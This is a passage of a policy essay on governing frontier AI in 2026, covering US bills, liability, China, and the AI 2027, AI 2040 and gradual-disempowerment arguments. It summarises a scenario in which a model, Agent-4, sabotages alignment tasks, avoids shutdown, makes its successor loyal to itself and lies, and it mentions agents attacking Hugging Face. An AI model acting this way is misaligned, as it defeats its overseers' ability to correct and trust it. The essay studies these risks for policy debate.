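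Even 1% a month is a very high risk for a law to permit. The Project points out that US aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It also warns that companies would press the assessors to call their models safe. Two of its own researchers, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, are more pessimistic. They argue, as quoted in Common Dreams, that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers case by case, so companies might carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". If they are right, the cruder rules on computing power are safer, because an auditor can count chips without predicting what a new model will do.

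The Project would start pacing aggressively when AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner, but all want to try moderate versions of pacing immediately.

### The fight in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, is the most developed federal bill, and Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls it the strongest so far. The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to amuse's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. These companies would have to hire licensed organisations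 to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, including for models they use only internally. The government could impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophe were imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for verification by licensed organisations, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to act earlier.

Anthropic's position has varied. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October and Politico obtained.

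| | Amodei's June essay | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government may block a model | Unacceptable risk in any of four areas | Imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 people killed or badly hurt | Unacceptable risk, or too much capability for the safeguards in place |
| What it may block | Deployment | Release or deployment, if a federal judge agrees | Release, internal use and training |

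The October draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes that Anthropic had said in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, first called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By November 30 he was much harsher, and Common Dreams quotes him as saying that this was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported and that it attempted none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities, and Bullock will have been too cynical if Anthropic lobbies for a bill that lets officials block internal training.

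The industry's main fight has been over whether federal law should override, or pre-empt, state law. In 2025 congressional Republicans tried to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban as "far too blunt", according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trump ordered a Justice Department task force that December to challenge state AI laws, and that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. A related draft in June proposed pre-empting state laws on how companies build models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI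 Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI" in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

The industry reasonably complains about the number of state AI laws. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, and a small company can't afford a lawyer for each. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, claims that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, an estimate that rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The complaint is much stronger for companies that make ordinary AI products than for the few frontier developers, which can easily afford to comply with several sets of rules.

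Companies have also put money into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed to supporting candidates who favour light national rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group on the other side. These figures cover only early commitments, not the whole election. They are small compared with what is at stake, since Anthropic now earns $20 million in under three hours.

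In November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws stay in force, and adding disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

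Legislators therefore have their own reasons to pass a binding rule and could do so, but it would be difficult. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must win over four Republicans. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, who expects Trump's administration to veto anything that passes. Overriding a veto would take the votes of about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

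### Whether liability would be enough

Some people would rather have courts hold AI companies liable for harm than create a new agency. Liability applies to every company and doesn't require officials to predict what will go wrong. Its main weakness is that no company can pay for damage that costs more than everything it owns.

To get round this, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in small accidents to reflect the large disasters the same carelessness could have caused. Suppose an accident does $10 million of damage, and one in every thousand such accidents would instead have done $10 trillion. The company would pay about $10 billion. After the Hugging Face attack, ordinary damages would have been trivial for OpenAI, while damages on this scale would have made containment a serious financial concern. But a jury would have to estimate the one-in-a-thousand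 chance, and the scheme only works if small accidents happen before the large one.

The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna also wants criminal penalties. These would affect executives personally, because they can't escape prison through bankruptcy, but the penalties would still take effect after the harm.

Under Amodei's proposal, a company that obeyed the new rules would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains. He is right to combine regulation with liability, because a company that only had to follow the rules would have no legal reason to fix a danger the rules missed.

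### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies come to control their regulator, or shape its rules to keep competitors out. Developers of open models have the most to fear from such rules, because they can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, or stop someone from removing its safeguards. A rule that demands either could amount to a ban on open models.

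HotAir relays a complaint that the sample legislation Anthropic circulated sets the threshold for a frontier model too low, at 10^25 operations. Today's leading models use around 10^27, so the rule would cover models that use 1% as much computing power. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. The objection is fair, and it weakens Amodei's assurance that his proposals fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Legislators could easily fix the problem by raising the threshold as computing grows or by adding a minimum revenue, as the FRONTIER Act does for its heaviest duties.

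The supply of assessors is harder to fix. Amuse imagines a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works like a ban. HotAir adds that the existing evaluators are too close to Anthropic. The field is small and Anthropic pays some of its evaluators, though much of HotAir's case is gossip about who lives with whom. If a levy on all developers paid for assessments and the government assigned the assessors, a company could not shop for a friendly one. The FRONTIER Act would have government auditors check every year whether there are enough assessors and whether they are independent.

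Political abuse is a danger as well as capture by companies, because a president who can block models can also use that power to punish a company he dislikes. Trump's administration had already banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February. The AI Futures Project warns that its risk cap is more open to such abuse than simple limits on computing power, which apply equally to every frontier company and leave little room for favouritism. A risk cap could do more to prevent loss of control, but it would also give whoever controls the assessors power over the whole industry.

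Some legislators think these measures are too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. A ban is harder for companies to capture than a licensing system, because there are no licenses to grant. It would also cost them much more, so they would fight it much harder.

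### Losing the lead to China

An American law binds only American companies. Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up, InfoCom reports. HotAir gives this argument some support, noting that Chinese companies released the weights of new flagship models nearly every month in 2026, and that 33 researchers at Chinese companies and universities published a road map to recursive self-improvement in September.

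Amodei proposes slowing China down by other means. He wants to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power remotely, protect model weights from theft and crack down on distillation. Congress may do some of this soon, as Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. These restrictions are needed because the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then and Nvidia later halted sales of the main model.

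The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, by leaving them less to distil and copy. It puts the current American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. Poor security also makes racing less useful. If China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, going faster mostly brings the danger forward for both countries. A slower company that used the time to secure its weights could end up with a larger lead.

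These replies work for a limited slowdown. They assume that the United States can tell how close China is and speed up again in time. Chinese companies might also rely less on American models if those models stopped improving. The Project thinks domestic rules can gain at most a year or so, while an agreement with China could gain years or even decades.

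## Two written scenarios: AI 2027 and AI 2040

The United States and China would each need a reason to sign an agreement to slow AI, and to keep it. The AI Futures Project has written two long scenarios whose outcomes depend on those reasons. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) forecasts a race to superintelligence that no agreement stops in time. *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026), also known as Plan A, is a recommendation in which the two countries make a deal and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Both scenarios are detailed enough for readers to check whether each company and government has a reason to do what the plot requires.

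### From automated research to a vote

The leading company in *AI 2027* is a fictional American developer, OpenBrain. Its US rivals are three to nine months behind, and China's best company, DeepCent, starts out about six months behind. OpenBrain uses its best models for AI research, and *AI 2027* tracks the speedup with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain finds as many better methods in one week as its staff would find in three weeks without AI. Better methods account for about half of normal AI progress, and more computing power accounts for the rest.

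| Date in the story | Model | Multiplier | What OpenBrain does to stay ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Trains the model to be especially good at AI research |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Keeps the model for its own research instead of selling it |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Lets the model reason in a form that people can't read |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 | Leaves nearly all research work to AI |
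| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Relies on it for daily operations and cybersecurity |

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, which convinces the White House that it is in an arms race. In July the trailing US companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain already has the president's support. By August, China has only 10% of the world's AI computing power and is falling further behind. It wants an arms control treaty, but the Americans think they are winning and aren't interested.

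The most dangerous step comes in March. Today's models reason mostly in text, and each token carries about 17 bits of information. Agent-3 passes itself long lists of numbers that could hold over 1,000 times as much. This makes it more capable, but researchers can no longer check its reasoning. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the story would be much more hopeful if the first AI systems to automate research still reasoned in readable English.

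The direct cause of Agent-4's misalignment is its training, not competition. The training rewards succeeding at tasks and giving answers that look honest, and outside a few easily checked areas, nobody can tell whether those answers are honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to Agent-4 and it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been devoting part of its ability to sabotaging them.

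The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but the evidence against it is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. In October the committee must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

Competition matters most here. If OpenBrain stopped completely, DeepCent would need about two months to catch up, or longer because it has less computing power. OpenBrain could therefore pause briefly and keep its lead, but the committee cannot know that a brief pause will be enough.

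### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some quick fixes. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. The government gives Agent-5 control over robot factories and weapons because China is doing the same with its own AI. The two countries' AI systems then arrange a false peace and build a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

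In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English. It speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4 by then, so OpenBrain gives up about 70% of its research speed to be able to monitor the model. By December, DeepCent has caught up.

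OpenBrain recovers because the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the projects of its five leading US rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's share. This ending therefore depends on eliminating competition inside the United States. Competition with China continues, and researchers who later beg for more time to check a superintelligent model don't get it.

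In July 2028, American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty. The Chinese system is misaligned and secretly betrays its own government in exchange for a share of the resources in space. Both countries switch to chips that can run only AI systems bound by the treaty. Around 2030, a bloodless coup planned by the AI systems overthrows China's government, and a world government forms under obvious US control.

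At the end of this story, the committee controls the AI systems. It has between 10 and 20 members, half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the president. Members can read one another's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for any of them to plot against the others. The committee gives both parties equal AI help in the 2028 election. The story leaves open whether the committee later hands its power to Congress and the public or keeps it permanently.

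In the slowdown ending, humanity avoids losing control to AI by letting a very small group come close to ruling the world, which leaves open how good that future would be. Kokotajlo and colleagues think slowing down was the better choice in October 2027, but they don't recommend this ending. They say it requires luck, optimistic assumptions about alignment and "virtuous people winning power struggles". MIRI, a research institute that expects AI to be extremely hard to align, published a harsher assessment on its website. *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic one and says the other contains "wildly optimistic miracles".

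### How the forecast has done

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. Overall, progress on the numerical predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, AI 2027 predicted that AI would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025, but the best model reached about 81% at the end of that year. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

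If the events in AI 2027 unfolded at 65% of the predicted speed from its publication in April 2025, an AI better than the best human programmers would arrive in March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence would arrive around May 2029 instead of December 2027. This is a small error for such a bold forecast, but the forecasters assessed their own accuracy, and 2025 was the easy part to predict. They considered everything after 2026 much more speculative, because AI would by then be accelerating its own development.

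Some of the predictions for 2026 can also be checked against figures from this year.

| Prediction for 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The leading company earns $35 billion in the year | Anthropic earned $33.25 billion in nine months |
| China is about six months behind | Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months |
| The leader is three to nine months ahead of its US rivals | The top US companies are weeks apart |
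| By the end of the year, AI doubles the rate at which the leader finds better methods, so total progress is about 1.5 times as fast | METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to three |

The pace of progress predicted in *AI 2027* looks accurate, and may even have been too slow for 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, also credits it with predicting that coding agents would take over quickly in early 2026.

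AI 2027 has been partly right about incentives. As in the story, developers use their strongest models internally first, and fear of China is the main argument against slowing down. But in the story only the trailing companies want regulation, whereas in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic asked for limits that would bind them. OpenAI also paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face, without a government committee forcing it to. That pause was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up 70% of research speed, so it doesn't show how a company would vote on whether to keep using a system like Agent-4.

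### The deal in AI 2040

Plan A starts from the same fear of a race but describes how the two governments could avoid one. AI is a major issue in the 2028 presidential election, and a worried president then decides to negotiate with China. The two countries rush into a first deal and gradually turn it into a robust system of rules and inspections. They ban runaway recursive self-improvement and spend about a decade on alignment. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* adds that they try to spread the technology's power widely and keep every step reversible.

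In *AI 2040*, the companies do not merge into one project. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen as wanting "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely". Keeping multiple companies makes rule by one company less likely than in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

The governments use what the authors call total research transparency to decide what to forbid. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes their summary: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." If one side dislikes some of the research, the two discuss it and may agree to ban it. The public sees the research too. This openness should slow the race, as immediate publication does in Gan's model, and in this scenario foreign rivals also publish.

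Each side gives up a lot. American companies lose their trade secrets, and the United States accepts limits on a race it is winning. China has to let foreigners inspect its most sensitive laboratories and data centres, and loses its chance to overtake the United States. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a stricter proposal, acknowledges similar drawbacks for the United States, including the loss of its technological lead, leaks of sensitive information through inspections, and losses for industry and financial markets. It argues that the agreement is still worthwhile because racing is even more dangerous.

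Plan A requires less sacrifice from consumers and investors, because the AI systems that are already safe enough keep spreading through the economy. Although the plan is a slowdown, it would still bring the fastest economic change in history. *AI 2027's author returns* reports that the economy is nearly doubling every year and that only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. Everyone else depends largely on a Citizen's Dividend. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement quotes a footnote that puts the rise in the average person's real wealth during the 2030s at about 200-fold, or 70% a year.

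Kokotajlo sees a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A, and about a 15% risk of catastrophe even if they do, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) notes on a podcast interview with him. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt the plan and the world avoids catastrophe, though he thinks other paths could also turn out well. Lawfare later interviewed him about why he had changed his estimate of how likely adoption is.

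### How each side would check the other

Neither country would trust the other's word, so the deal depends on counting chips. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, which few factories can make. In Alexander's account, inspectors audit those factories and then check that the chips are in declared data centres, which the plan calls whitesites. These checks cover 98.5% of chips. He expects some of the necessary technology to take another one to two years.

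Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *AI 2027* discusses several methods. The simplest is to switch the chips off, which is easy to check but leaves an enormous amount of expensive hardware idle. Another is to seal each chip in a tamper-resistant box with a device that reports whether the chip's work complies with the treaty. Each country would help design the devices and watch them being installed. Spying would provide a further check, but a rival could hide a training run in a secret data centre.

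If research speed were proportional to computing power, the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss would be far too few for a competitive secret project. But an algorithm that needed only one sixty-seventh of the computing power would let those hidden chips do as much as all the world's chips could when the deal began. Plan A therefore holds back algorithmic progress and lets the number of monitored chips keep growing, which also reduces any hidden stock's share of the total.

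Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* criticize this compromise. One thinks researchers will probably find a much more efficient algorithm, which publishing all research would then give to everyone, so he would make sharing such ideas a crime. Someone replies that if only the two governments had the algorithm, each could secretly run superintelligent systems, so secrecy might also wreck the deal. Another commenter would rather severely restrict chips and let algorithms improve, which he thinks could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

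One of the authors answers that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the danger. Plan A also includes the option of an outright shutdown, called Plan S, which he says might be better than the main plan.

### What exists so far

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25, 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Such a channel could prevent a panic after an accident like the Hugging Face attack, but it doesn't limit which AI models either country trains.

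| What Plan A needs | Where it stood by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A way for the two governments to talk about AI | Exists, in an early form |
| Leaders who think the race is too dangerous to run | Missing in Washington, where Trump opposed the call to slow down |
| US legal power over frontier developers | Partial, since the FRONTIER Act hasn't passed and emergency powers are untested for this purpose |
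| A reliable count of AI chips | Missing, with some of the technology one to two years away |
| Inspectors inside developers | Six METR employees at Anthropic, and nothing similar between the two countries |
| Open research | Missing, since Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful |
| An agreed measure of dangerous capability | OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed one that rivals can't yet use |

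Several of these would be useful even if China never signed anything. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo wants countries to regulate AI at home first, and the AI Futures Project's domestic pacing plan could build up the inspectors and chip records a treaty would need. The second condition is the hardest to meet. Like the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, governments would presumably weigh the danger against the gains from racing, and Washington and Beijing may estimate that danger very differently.

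### Holding rivals back by threatening sabotage

States could also restrain each other without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and this threat should deter any state from trying. The sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference, then escalate to cyberattacks on data centres and finally to bombing them. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers are already close to this kind of deterrence, and recommends that they make it more stable by stating clearly what would trigger an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

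The appeal of this idea is that it requires no trust. But the threat has to be credible. Suppose a state gains *G* if its project succeeds, loses *C* if rivals sabotage it, and gets nothing if it never tries. Sabotage deters it only if the chance of detection and successful attack is above

*G*/(*G* + *C*).

This is 50% if the prize is as large as the loss, and 80% if the prize is four times as large. A state that believes superintelligence would let it rule the world would value the prize very highly.

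Rivals may struggle to reach such a probability. Satellites can detect a data centre but not a better algorithm, and rivals would have little time to notice a project that improves itself within months. No event as unmistakable as a missile launch would show that a rival has crossed the threshold. In *AI 2027*, the United States tries to sabotage DeepCent after the theft of Agent-2 but does little damage, because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks. A later campaign slows China by 40%, so a year's progress takes 20 months. Even a successful attack therefore mostly delays a rival, and the attacker has to keep attacking.

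The worst problem is escalation. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack, but sabotage requires a state to attack a nuclear-armed rival first, perhaps on weak evidence. A state that fears this will hide its research and harden its data centres, which makes them harder to inspect as well as to attack. Sabotage makes rule by one state less likely, but it also makes war more likely and gives neither side much help with alignment. It might work better as the penalty for breaking a treaty than as a replacement for one.

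### Too fast, too centralised or too hopeful

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among those who expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people and institutions limit how quickly a technology transforms the economy, however capable it is in the laboratory. This objection is stronger against the robot factories that *AI 2027* describes in 2028 than against its account of AI research, which needs far fewer people to cooperate. In the scenario, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at 50 times human speed, but limited computing power means that research goes only 50 times as fast. Kokotajlo and colleagues also accept that the developments they describe in 2027 could take up to five years instead of one.

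The objection about centralisation is stronger. *AI 2027* has one company that matters in each country, while the real race has three close US leaders and many Chinese companies that give their models away. A committee that can stop OpenBrain can't stop all of them. Plan A has more companies but still relies on two governments each acting as a single decision-maker. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Congress controls spending, courts protect property, and private companies own the American laboratories and data centres. He adds that AI could strengthen the Party's hold on Chinese society even if China never leads the world in AI.

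The reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why an alarmed US government wouldn't simply take over the unpopular AI companies. Nationalisation would be easier to explain to voters than a ten-year treaty, and it would probably put a small committee in control, as in *AI 2027*.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* praises the plan's openness but objects that its treaty is only half a deal, because the plan details how governments would see all use of computing power but not how they would decide what to allow. This matters most when they disagree. If research may continue until both countries agree to ban it, either can keep a dangerous project going. If research needs both countries' permission, either can block the other's progress, and the country that is behind has a strong reason to do so.

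Scenarios can't show how likely any of this is. Eli Lifland, who helped write both AI 2027 and AI 2040, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a vague claim is more likely to be true but a detailed one is more useful to think with. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole plot has only about an 11% chance of happening, but a vivid story feels more likely than that. The Centre for Future Generations, a European research institute, describes its own AI scenarios as "not predictive" and uses them to identify plausible paths and decision points.

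A scenario can show that a path is consistent, meaning that every actor has a reason for each step. The race ending meets this standard uncomfortably well, since hardly anyone in it has to act against what they see as their own interests. The slowdown ending needs a committee that doesn't abuse its power. Plan A could also meet the standard if both governments come to fear the race more than they fear each other. Kokotajlo's 5–20% estimate is largely a guess about whether they will.

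## Whether people keep influence when AI is obedient but competition continues

*AI 2040* describes a successful slowdown that still leaves most Americans without paid work. They could lose their influence even if every AI system obeyed orders and nobody seized power. They would lose it if companies and governments no longer needed them, and those that still relied on people kept losing to those that didn't.

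*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that continued competition could end as badly as an AI takeover, even if alignment works and every AI system does what its owner wants.

### Why institutions serve people

People steer companies and governments deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence through the fact that institutions can't run without human work and thought. A company has to pay wages to get anything done, a government needs taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey him. This kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

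In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. Workers earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, so companies make things such as coffee and houses. If AI does the work, wages stop, and so does most consumer spending unless people get money some other way.

Competition has changed how people live without making them better off. Early farmers were often shorter and worse fed than foragers, but farmland supported many more people, so farming spread. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 study of rivalry between states, which argues that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". In the industrial age, it has mostly been effective to educate and employ people, which has also been good for them, but AI could make it no longer effective.

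### How AI could replace people in the economy, culture and government

| | What it needs from people now | What AI could supply instead | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and custom | Cheaper work, and sales between automated companies | Wages, strikes and boycotts |
| Culture | People to create, repeat and believe ideas | Endless content, companions and advice | A limit on how harmful a successful idea can be |
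| State | Taxes, soldiers, officials and consent | Taxes on AI profits, automated police and administrators | Bargaining power and the ability to refuse orders |

A company saves money by giving AI its routine work, and may gain even more by letting it make decisions. Suppose two retailers use the same AI to set prices, but one has a manager approve every change, which takes a day. If the AI is usually right, that retailer's prices are always a day out of date, and its owners will want to stop requiring the manager's approval, even if they like her. Employers also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes on people and almost nothing comparable on AI. Students have little reason to spend years learning a trade that they expect AI to take over, which leaves fewer skilled people to compete with it.

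Wages could rise for a while before they fall. If AI does nine of the ten tasks in building a house almost for free, many more people can afford a house, and builders who can do the tenth task become scarce and well paid. Once AI can do the tenth task for $2 an hour, nobody will pay a builder much more than that. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

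Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, thanks to dividends or state benefits, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. AI can produce more films and medicines, but not more land. If data centre operators outbid farmers and households for land and electricity, food and rent could become unaffordable even as the economy booms.

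The cultural part of the argument is the least obvious. An ideology needs believers, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what circulates, an idea could spread even if it harmed everyone who held it. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives an early example that did little actual harm. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Journalists and users wrote about it, later models were trained on what they wrote, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

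A culture can also flourish but have little influence. Kulveit and colleagues point to Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider audience than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position, with plenty of good art but with lonely people who prefer AI companions to each other.

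Governments also have a reason to automate, since a country with a slower army or bureaucracy may lose to its rivals. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay carrying out orders. An obedient AI does neither, so the better alignment works, the more completely automation removes this check on rulers. Elections could continue, but voters would find it hard to tell who had decided anything if legislators asked AI what to pass, had it draft the law and relied on it to explain what the law meant.

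The obvious remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. The state now depends on people's taxes, which gives them influence over it. If it instead taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would lose that influence and come to depend on the state. If people asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, officials would gain power over what voters hear. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of the profit on lobbying, as AI investors already do.

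The weakest assumption in this argument is that people wouldn't stop the process. Owners of obedient AI can ask it where the process is leading. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people slowly lose power. Voters who are losing their jobs may well interrupt that progress, and AI was already a major issue in the American elections of November 2026. Kulveit and colleagues answer that coordination will get harder as AI gains influence over politics and culture. If they are right, voters will have less power to act by the time they have lost their jobs and have the most reason to act.

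### Oil states and Norway

Countries that get much of their money from oil or minerals often neglect their citizens, because better schools don't increase that income. Economists call this the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to give governments and companies the same incentive to neglect people, since they would earn their money from AI systems and get no return on educating or employing people.

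Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies and their biggest customers provided a similar share elsewhere, they would see this as a sign that the curse was taking hold.

AI could be worse than oil in two ways. An oil state still needs people to run its army, ministries and ports, while AI could do those jobs too. Oil also runs out, which gives a far-sighted ruler a reason to develop other industries.

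The record of oil states is mixed, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Yet child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010 in Oman, and only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Drago and Laine cite research that attributes generosity like Oman's to the threat of revolt, which forced the ruler to buy support. They doubt that this threat would work against a government whose AI could spot every plot and whose drones could put down any uprising.

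Norway is the best counter-example. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for every Norwegian, and the country is one of the richest and happiest in the world. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for more than 60 years before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

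This is encouraging for today's rich democracies, which resemble Norway much more than Equatorial Guinea. But a comparison of countries that differ in so many ways can't prove that institutions made the difference. Norway also still gets most of its revenue from other sources, and needs its people to staff its hospitals and defend its borders. Its example shows that a democracy can share a windfall while it depends on its citizens, but no country has yet had the chance to show that a democracy will still share once it no longer needs them. Norway also didn't lose oil sales to less generous countries, because a barrel sells for the same price however the seller spends the money.

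Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a similar future, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and says AI might instead bring great abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Copying the competition

The main reply to the argument for gradual disempowerment is that people with obedient AI can compete as well as anyone. Suppose ruthless investors hold 1% of the world's resources and everyone else holds 99%. Everyone else can tell their own AI to copy whatever the ruthless investors do to get richer. If each 1% of resources is equally effective, they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future.

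The alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the premise of this reply in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He wrote about people competing with misaligned AI, but the same reasoning applies to people competing with ruthless owners of aligned AI. The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

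The influence people keep must be flexible, meaning they can decide later how to use it. A family doesn't need to know today what it will want in 2100, because its AI could invest as shrewdly as anyone else's and let the family decide later how to spend the proceeds. People could stay influential without working, as retired people who own shares do.

But strategy-stealing only preserves the shares of wealth and power that people already have. According to the World Inequality Report, the poorer half of the world gets about 8% of income and owns about 2% of wealth. If human work became worthless and strategy-stealing then worked perfectly, these people would keep their 2% of wealth. Schemes to share AI's profits could raise that share, but someone would have to set them up first.

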